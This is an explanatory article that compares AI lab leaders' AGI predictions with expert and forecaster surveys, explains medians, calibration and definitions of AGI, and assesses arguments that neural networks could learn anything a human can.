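# When will AI match human learning? Technology chiefs' predictions compared with expert surveys

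## What is an AI timeline, and whose forecasts are being compared?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and much of the difference depends on who is forecasting.

In early 2025 the leaders of AI companies spoke of AGI arriving in two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, thought it would probably come during Donald Trump's presidential term. Time reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Researchers in the wider field gave much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart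 and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023, the largest such survey published at that point. Their pooled answers gave a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". HLMI is a higher bar because it requires unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could meet OpenAI's definition many years before it reaches HLMI if the last few tasks prove hard to automate. Time missed this distinction when it described the survey's 10% chance by 2027 as a chance of AI outperforming people on "most tasks". The survey had asked about every task.

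Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the researchers found the gap between the two dates surprising, and they could not fully explain it.

A more recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Unlike HLMI, this definition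 excludes mainly physical jobs such as plumbing.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of the same technology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The HLMI question is about the earliest of these stages, since respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

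### Most likely year, median and distribution

Someone who predicts AGI in 2028 could mean that 2028 is the single most likely year (the mode), or that AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then (the median). The two often differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive much later than expected, or never. Probability therefore tends to be concentrated in the nearer years and to decline gradually over many later ones.

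Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster writes down the following chances. The numbers are invented.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 7% |
| 2028 | 12% | 19% |
| 2029 | 10% | 29% |
| 2030 | 8% | 37% |
| 2031 | 6% | 43% |
| 2032 | 5% | 48% |
| 2033 | 4% | 52% |
| 2034–2040 | 18% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2028, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2033, so the median is 2033, five years later. The forecaster also believes there is an 81% chance that 2028 will end without AGI, which most people wouldn't gather from hearing "2028". This distribution is plausible. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the average forecast on the website Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

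Journalists have confused the two figures. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress, published in April 2025 by a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the most likely year. It suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland, another of the forecasters, recalled in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

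When the team later released a new forecasting model, The Guardian and several other newspapers compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output, which was based on median assumptions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians with medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates Kokotajlo's shift by about a year.

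Averages are even worse, because a few enormous answers can swamp all the others. In one version of the 2023 survey, respondents gave the number of years until FAOL would have a 50% chance. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000, according to the raw figures in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

Even a median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The researchers' median of 2047 is the 50% point on a curve that reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points from such a curve. A pooled curve also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

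Some forecast dates depend on a condition that people often omit when repeating them. The HLMI forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption. LEAP's expert median of 2050, from a survey in April and May 2026, applies only if most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Treating those medians as one person's forecast gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall between those years.

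### Who is forecasting

Lab leaders are the chief technology officers, chief scientists, presidents and chief executives of the companies building the most advanced models. A chief technology officer typically oversees what the engineers build, how much computing power each project gets, and whether a system is ready for release. The job gives an early view of unreleased models and of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Sarma and colleagues count this evidence, which outsiders mostly cannot see, among the most informative. But lab leaders also have money and reputations at stake in AI, and their work has not trained them as forecasters. 80,000 Hours judges them to have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but still too optimistic.

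Published AI researchers know the technology first-hand, and as a group they are less heavily selected for believing that AGI is close. But Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Researchers who have spent their careers on one family of algorithms may have a poor view of the whole field, and those outside the companies generally don't see new models before the public does.

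Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate prediction, mostly about near-term political and economic events. They are practised at weighing evidence and quantifying uncertainty, skills that few executives or researchers have had to demonstrate. But many know far less about AI than those groups do. The AGI forecasts that 80,000 Hours cites, from 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, also predate ChatGPT's release.

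Open forecasting communities let almost anyone take part. Metaculus, the best known, pools its users' forecasts, including nearly 2,000 on its main AGI question. The pooled forecasts change quickly in response to news and have a good record on short-range questions, but the people who choose to forecast AGI seem unusually interested in AI.

These groups overlap. LEAP counts industry leaders among its experts, and Lifland also helps lead Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters who have studied AI closely. In 2023 that team put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, much higher than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would have put it. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more on this question.

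### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, around seventy of a hundred events given a 70% chance should occur. A single event is very weak evidence of calibration. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so they would not be proved wrong if it hasn't arrived by then, or even if it has, since one-in-ten events do happen.

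Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for the arrival of AGI. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's record on smaller questions, such as when AI will manage a particular task or reach a particular test score. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster may do well on short-term, well-specified questions and badly on long-term, vague ones.

Settling a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025) noted that the post gave no timeline. Around the same time, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview. It is hard to think of an event that would prove Altman's claim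 about knowing how to build AGI false on any particular day. A prediction of "AGI soon" has the same problem, because "soon" sets no deadline and there is no agreed test for AGI.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year at 80% success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Because the forecast has the form "X by month Y", anyone can check it against METR's figure in January 2027.

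Forecasters can define AGI in a way that can be checked, but this has drawbacks. Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours says this test is too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, but also too lax, because a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP lets a majority of its own panel decide whether AGI has arrived.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, reportedly defined AGI by profit. Time reported in January 2025 that, under their undisclosed agreement, AGI would be achieved when a system could generate the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, which then stood at $100 billion. OpenAI's board would make the final declaration at its "reasonable discretion." Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a system could presumably earn that much without doing the full range of human cognitive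 work, or do that work and earn less.

### Why the choice of source matters

Governments, investors and people planning for AI safety all act on these dates, but they risk different mistakes. The main problem for governments is having enough time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the lab leaders' shortest forecasts are correct, public bodies would have to do much of their preparation drastically faster, or events would overtake it. In wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

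Investors face a different difficulty, since those who know the technology best are often the ones asking for money. Barfield (2025) observes in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* that company leaders' predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. Optimistic forecasts may also bring the date forward by attracting funding and talent, so the size of the investment is not independent proof that the leaders are right.

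The median is less useful for safety planning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that even if the company leaders are too optimistic, people should plan for the possibility as they would for a chance of another giant pandemic by 2030. On that view, the most useful number in the researchers' survey may be the 10% chance by 2027, which came from the same group that gave the late median.

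In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because informed people continue to disagree, most of us should consider a wide range of dates, and that picking the "short" or "long" camp is a mistake. A wide range still includes the next few years. The 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the common errors.

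## What have technology chiefs and other lab leaders predicted, and on what grounds?

In 2018 Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, gave a talk called "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" He thought that year that nobody could. He explained his reasons in written testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in June 2018, and again in a long podcast interview in 2019. Many later predictions from AI companies rest on versions of the same reasoning.

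### Brockman's argument

Brockman started from the idea of a machine that learns. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was new to programming. Turing thought it would be too hard to write rules for answering every possible question, so he suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Neural networks follow the same general idea. These programs are made of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections as they work through examples.

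In *Greg Brockman*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman began his argument with the perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks. By his account, the New York Times reported in 1959 that it would one day recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. It could do none of this, and critics spent ten years discrediting the approach until the funding dried up. Brockman thought interest returned in the 1980s mainly because people had bigger computers, though their networks still had only about 20 neurons. Then in 2012 a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a network large enough to beat every other method at sorting images into categories.

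In *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 essay, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that progress in AI had stalled several times over sixty years. The basic method lasted, however. Brockman concluded that earlier researchers had given up on neural networks after testing them at sizes where they could not have worked.

The second step was that the same method kept working on new problems. Brockman told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that all AI at the time used "one core technique". Accuracy on a difficult image recognition test had risen from 75% in 2011, before neural networks were used, to around 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for people. Neural networks had also taken over speech recognition and machine translation. In games, they had progressed from Atari in 2013 to Go in 2015 and then to Dota 2, a complicated team video game in which OpenAI's system had reached semi-professional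 level.

He also had an explanation for this breadth. Engineers can't supply by hand all the knowledge a program needs to solve harder problems, so they have to let it learn more for itself, which makes it easier to apply to other problems. Work on difficult tasks therefore tends to produce general methods, even when generality isn't the aim.

The third step was about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a network. Brockman testified that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's Law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given a 12-fold increase. (Both totals imply a period of about five years and four months, so "six years" was a round number.) Data was also becoming less of an obstacle, because networks could now learn from unlabelled text or make their own data by simulation. The Dota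 system, for example, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

Brockman expected the growth in compute to continue, and said OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups designing new AI hardware. Five more years of doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied compute by roughly another 145,000. Networks also seemed to have plenty of room to grow, since those of 2018 usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, though Brockman warned that the numbers weren't directly comparable. The abstract of his keynote that September, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018), summarized the case as "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation".

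Brockman told Congress that OpenAI didn't know whether this would be enough for AGI or whether it would take a future breakthrough, and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument holds if its conclusion is only that near-term AGI can't be ruled out. To rule it out in 2018, a sceptic would have needed to know that extra compute would soon stop helping or that some necessary idea was still decades away, and nobody knew either. Brockman didn't claim to know the opposite. "We're in a bit of a fog," he told VentureBeat just before the hearing, when a reporter brought up researchers who thought the field would have to move past deep learning.

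But this is a very modest conclusion, which people can accept whether they give AGI a 5% or a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't rule out an arrival that soon either, giving high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027.

The stronger conclusion, that AGI *will* arrive soon, doesn't follow. Nobody could say how much compute AGI would take, so a trend in compute can't give a date unless one assumes an amount. The trend also couldn't go on indefinitely. If ordinary chip progress accounted for a factor of 12, the remaining factor of 25,000 had to come from elsewhere, such as specialised chips, more machines working together and bigger budgets. Companies can't increase their budgets at that rate for long.

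The second step also has a gap, because a method that can learn many tasks is different from a single system that can do them all. In 2018 researchers typically trained separate networks for translation, image recognition and Dota, each with plenty of suitable data or a fast simulator. Brockman acknowledged the need for data when he said that networks could learn to translate between any two languages "provided we have the training data". Much of the work that people do, like running a company, has no simulator and produces little suitable data.

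In 2019 Brockman told Fridman that scaling up existing systems would not produce AGI by itself, because there were "missing ideas", above all about reasoning. People can get a better answer by thinking for longer, but GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, used the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produced, however hard the question. He suggested that a model might write out a sequence of thoughts and keep only the last part, which is close to how OpenAI's reasoning models have worked since 2024. But he said that the solution might be a small tweak or might need many ideas and decades of work, so there was no way to work out a date for AGI.

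If Brockman is right, the people who believed in the perceptron had the correct basic idea but were still more than fifty years early, so even the history gives less reason to trust predicted dates than it first seems to.

Brockman sometimes went further than his argument allowed. In the same interview he said that the timeline was uncertain but that AGI would come "certainly within our lifetimes" and possibly much sooner than people would expect. Nothing in the three steps of his argument supports "certainly". His prediction does allow for a long wait, however, because he was 31 and could easily live into the 2060s, well past the surveyed researchers' median of 2047.

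### Who said that AI will learn anything people can?

The best-known version of this claim comes from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist but never its technology chief. On 6 June 2025 he spoke at the University of Toronto's spring convocation (Shimabukuro, 2025), where he was receiving an honorary degree, as Kalvapalle (2025) reported for the university. By then he had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

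The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes Sutskever as saying, "Anything which I can learn … the AI could do as well." The omitted words extend the claim to anything anyone in the audience could learn. He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things.

Brockman made no claim this strong in his testimony or his 2019 interview. The closest he came in the testimony was to say that neural networks were proving able to match "a surprising amount of human capability". Anyone who attributes the "anything" claim to OpenAI's technology chief in 2018 is therefore paraphrasing him and making him sound more confident than he was in those texts.

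Sutskever's argument also differs from Brockman's because it is about what is possible in principle and has no premise about time. Someone could agree that the brain is a computer and still expect engineers to need another century to match it. The argument also depends on digital networks being able to reproduce whatever matters about the brain. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever compared artificial neurons to biological ones but called the comparison an assumption. He had sometimes made a much narrower claim, that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second, which excludes anything a person has to stop and think about.

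### Dated predictions by lab leaders

Other lab leaders have been more willing to name dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has one of the longest forecasting records. He posted a forecast on his blog on the last day of 2011, repeated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, and stood by it on Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025. His reasoning, which he told Patel came from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, was that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that scale well increasingly valuable. Brockman's argument is much the same, but Legg was making it before the breakthrough of 2012.

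Speaking at Dartmouth College in June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected the next step to be "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar progression on Fridman's podcast that November, from high school to undergraduate to PhD level in successive years, though he admitted that people could quibble over which tasks he meant. These comparisons don't measure ability. Nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced, and a model can answer doctoral exam questions but still fail at things most teenagers can do. Murati also limited her prediction to specific tasks, and a system that reaches PhD level on those is not AGI.

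Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Many copies would run at once, making "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He gave further dates in a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit and in interviews with Patel in 2023 and 2026.

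Sam Altman made his predictions in a personal essay in September 2024, a Bloomberg interview in January 2025 and an OpenAI livestream in October 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made his on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Elon Musk made his in an interview with the New York Times, in a post on X and at Davos.

| Date | Speaker and role | Milestone | Deadline | Probability |
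|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2011 | Legg, co-founder, DeepMind | Human-level AGI | Mean 2028, most likely year 2025 | A full distribution |
| Jul 2020 | Musk, chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX | AI vastly smarter than humans | Within five years | None |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years | "Could" |
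| Oct 2023 | Legg, chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 | 50% |
| Mar 2024 | Musk, chief executive, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | "Probably" |
| Mar 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | "Probably" |
| Jun 2024 | Murati, chief technology officer, OpenAI | PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks | About a year and a half | None |
| Sep 2024 | Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | "Possible" |
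| Oct 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "Could" |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | AGI | January 2029, the end of Trump's term | "Probably" |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei | Country of geniuses in a datacenter | 2026 or 2027 | "Possibly" |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei | The same | 2030 | "Almost certainly" |
| Apr 2025 | Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | AGI | Five to ten years | None |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; an internal goal |
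| Dec 2025 | Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 2028 | 50% |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade | 50% |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026 |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei | Country of geniuses in a datacenter | One to three years | About 50% |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei | The same | Ten years | About 90% |

Only Legg, Hassabis and Amodei attached probabilities to their dates. Legg's were the most complete. In a 2011 online questionnaire, he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The range from 10% to 90% covers 32 years, though people tend to quote only the middle figure. In 2023 he joked to Patel that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, even though he had only ever said 50%.

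His blog post that year described a log-normal distribution, a curve that rises quickly and then falls away slowly. On such a curve the most likely wait comes first, then the median, then the mean, and the three have a fixed relationship:

median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

Counting from the end of 2011, Legg's most likely year (2025) was 14 years away and his mean (2028) was 17. That puts the median about 16 years away, around 2027, and the difference from 2028 is too small to matter much.

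The other leaders gave their forecasts in words, which makes them hard to compare. Altman's "possible" could mean almost any probability. His "a few thousand days" is also vague, since 2,000 days from his essay would end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. Amodei's February 2025 statement was better than most because it gave two dates with different levels of confidence. Quoting its "2026 or 2027" without "possibly", or without the much firmer 2030, changes the forecast.

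### Who changed their dates

Musk's dates have moved the most. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans within five years, by mid-2025. In March 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. By January 2026 he had moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, so the milestone was still less than two years away. He also moved his date for AI smarter than all of humanity combined, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

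Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts have hardly changed. Hassabis has said that DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a twenty-year project when they began in 2010, which also points to about 2030. Legg has kept his date of 2028 but now defines the milestone more precisely. By "minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, though it needn't match the best experts. He may have meant no more than that by "human level" in 2011, but it is easier to keep a forecast unchanged if you can clarify its target later.

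Altman has changed his milestones more than his dates, moving between AGI, superintelligence and an automated researcher. Some predictions attributed to him also need careful reading. Robb (2024), in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, reported that Altman thought AGI achievable by 2025, but did not quote him. The claim came from an interview with Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Asked what he was excited about in 2025, Altman answered "AGI", then added that he was more excited about having a child. He may have meant that AGI would arrive that year, or that he was looking forward to working on it. His answer is therefore weak evidence of a deadline, and his statement about Trump's presidential term is much better evidence.

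Altman's earlier forecasts were narrower. At a computing conference in February 2020, he expected an "explosion in the next few years" of language systems, according to Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*. That prediction included no date for AGI.

### How far the leaders disagree

Musk, Amodei, Legg and Hassabis predicted dates within about four years of each other, though not for the same milestone. In early 2026 Musk expected AI smarter than any human by 2027 at the latest. Amodei thought there were about even odds that his "country of geniuses" would exist by some point between 2027 and 2029. Legg's even-odds date was 2028, and Hassabis's was the end of the decade. Amodei's milestone is more demanding than Legg's, so their predictions differ more than the dates suggest.

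They disagree more about what still has to be invented. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". He spoke of having "line of sight". OpenAI had just stopped developing its video generator as a product in order to concentrate on the GPT series.

Brockman was much less certain in 2018, but the models had also changed since then. The GPT models of 2026 went through a further stage of training in which they practised solving problems, which was one way to address the gap in reasoning he had described to Fridman. As evidence, he mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. He also cited the much better models that the company expected to have later in the year, which outsiders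 could not examine. These are good reasons to be optimistic, but they don't settle the question. Brockman still called the strategy a bet, and agreed that OpenAI could be missing something by concentrating on it.

Other prominent figures rejected Brockman's claim. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* contrasts it with the views of Hassabis, who thinks that scaling language models won't be enough without further breakthroughs, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun has argued for years that language models don't understand the physical world, have no permanent memory and can't plan properly. Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models and has since left, is betting on simulations of human work in which AI systems can learn skills. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind is closer to Brockman's view. He compares predicting the next piece of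 text to evolution, a simple rule that can produce great complexity at a large enough scale. So Hassabis and Brockman can both expect AGI fairly soon while disagreeing about whether anyone yet knows how to build it. If Hassabis is right that more breakthroughs are needed, his predicted date depends on when they happen, which nobody can schedule.

By September 2026 Brockman was suggesting that AGI might already have arrived. At the press briefing for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters pressed him on whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded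 that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

In 2018 Brockman had given Congress OpenAI's older definition of AGI, which people could at least try to test. He said it included starting companies, making business deals and writing books. He did not say at the briefing that Astra could do these things.

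## What would it mean for a neural network to learn anything a human can?

Sutskever's claim that AI could learn anything a person can combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. For example, someone who says that a neural network can learn to keep a small firm's accounts might mean any of the following, each of which adds a condition to the one above it.

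1. Some network exists that would do the accounts correctly.
2. Training can find that network, given as much data and computing power as anyone likes.
3. Training can find it from about as much experience as a trainee bookkeeper gets.
4. A single system can go on learning while it works, picking up a new client's habits or a change in tax law without losing its old skills.
5. It can do all this cheaply enough to be worth using.

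The word "anything" makes every version of the claim hard to confirm. No list of successes would prove it, because there could still be a skill that people can learn and networks can't, and one such skill would refute it.

### The universal approximation theorem

When people say mathematicians have proved that neural networks can learn anything, they usually mean the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in several forms from 1989 onwards.

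An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. One common activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph is a flat line that bends upwards at one point. Adding together many such graphs, with bends in different places, produces a line made of short straight pieces. With enough pieces, this line can follow any unbroken curve as closely as needed, much as a polygon with enough sides approximates a circle.

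Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved a general version in 1993. Let σ be a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, and let *f* be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set *K* of inputs, each a list of *d* numbers. Then for any error ε > 0, however small, there are a number of neurons *N* and weights *aᵢ*, *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* such that

|*f*(*x*) − Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ *aᵢ* σ(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)| < ε for every *x* in *K*.

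In the bookkeeping example, *x* is the firm's paperwork written as numbers and *f*(*x*) is the correct entry in the accounts. If a continuous function can describe the skill well enough, some network can perform it to any desired accuracy. This supports only the weakest claim, that such a network exists.

For one thing, the theorem puts no useful upper limit on *N*. Dividing each input into ten ranges splits *K* into 10ᵈ cells, and an arbitrary function could behave differently in every cell. A greyscale picture of just 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which makes 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Human skills are presumably far more regular than arbitrary functions, so networks can approximate them with far fewer neurons, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

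The theorem also gives no way to find the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even for a network of three simple neurons, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe this means no method can do it quickly in every case. Researchers have found by experiment that training usually works anyway.

Finally, a learner sees only some examples of *f*, and infinitely many functions agree on those examples and differ everywhere else. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, but no one expects them to learn a skill such as bookkeeping. Universal approximation therefore doesn't explain why neural networks are good at learning.

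### The argument from the brain

Sutskever appealed to the brain, which is better evidence because it learns. People acquire skills through physical changes in their brains. A computer can simulate physical processes, in principle precisely enough to reproduce behaviour, and a large enough artificial network with enough memory can carry out the same computation. So some artificial network could learn whatever a person can.

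The weakest premise is that a computer can simulate everything relevant. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, though few neuroscientists agree. A more common objection is that a living neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one. That is true, but it only means the artificial network might have to be much larger. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program simulating a mind would not really understand anything, but such a program could still do tasks like accounting correctly.

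If the premises hold, all five versions of the claim are physically possible, including those about experience and cost. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, runs on roughly 20 watts, learns a trade within a couple of decades of birth and keeps learning afterwards. But the argument shows only that some machine with some method of learning could do the same, and that machine may be very different from today's networks.

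The argument leaves the method open, since nobody understands the brain's way of learning well enough to copy it. It also leaves open how much data an artificial learner would need. A newborn's brain is not blank, because evolution shaped its wiring over hundreds of millions of years, but the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, too little for much detailed knowledge. Like Sutskever's shorter version, the argument gives no date.

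### Can training find the skill?

To test this, researchers can let a company train a model however it likes, then set the model unfamiliar tasks and compare it with skilled people. METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve of this form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. Jobs such as bookkeeping require far more than 50% reliability, but on this curve a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about three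 minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, which would take a great many very short tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models' horizons reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Together with AI's recent proofs of long-standing mathematical conjectures, these results are strong evidence that training can teach models very difficult skills when a computer can check the answers.

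However, the horizon is not an even scale of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on recent progress, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago. The newest figures have a different weakness. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, points out that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

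Models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models were improving. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is hard to say how fast the gap is closing because there are so few tasks of this kind.

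One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. It works well for code and mathematics because a computer can give the reward immediately. No one can immediately reward a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. People learn this kind of judgment from slow and unclear feedback, so if the argument from the brain is sound, a machine could too, though it may need a different method.

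Ordinary work also seems harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The same month, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own staff gave them than on METR's original tasks.

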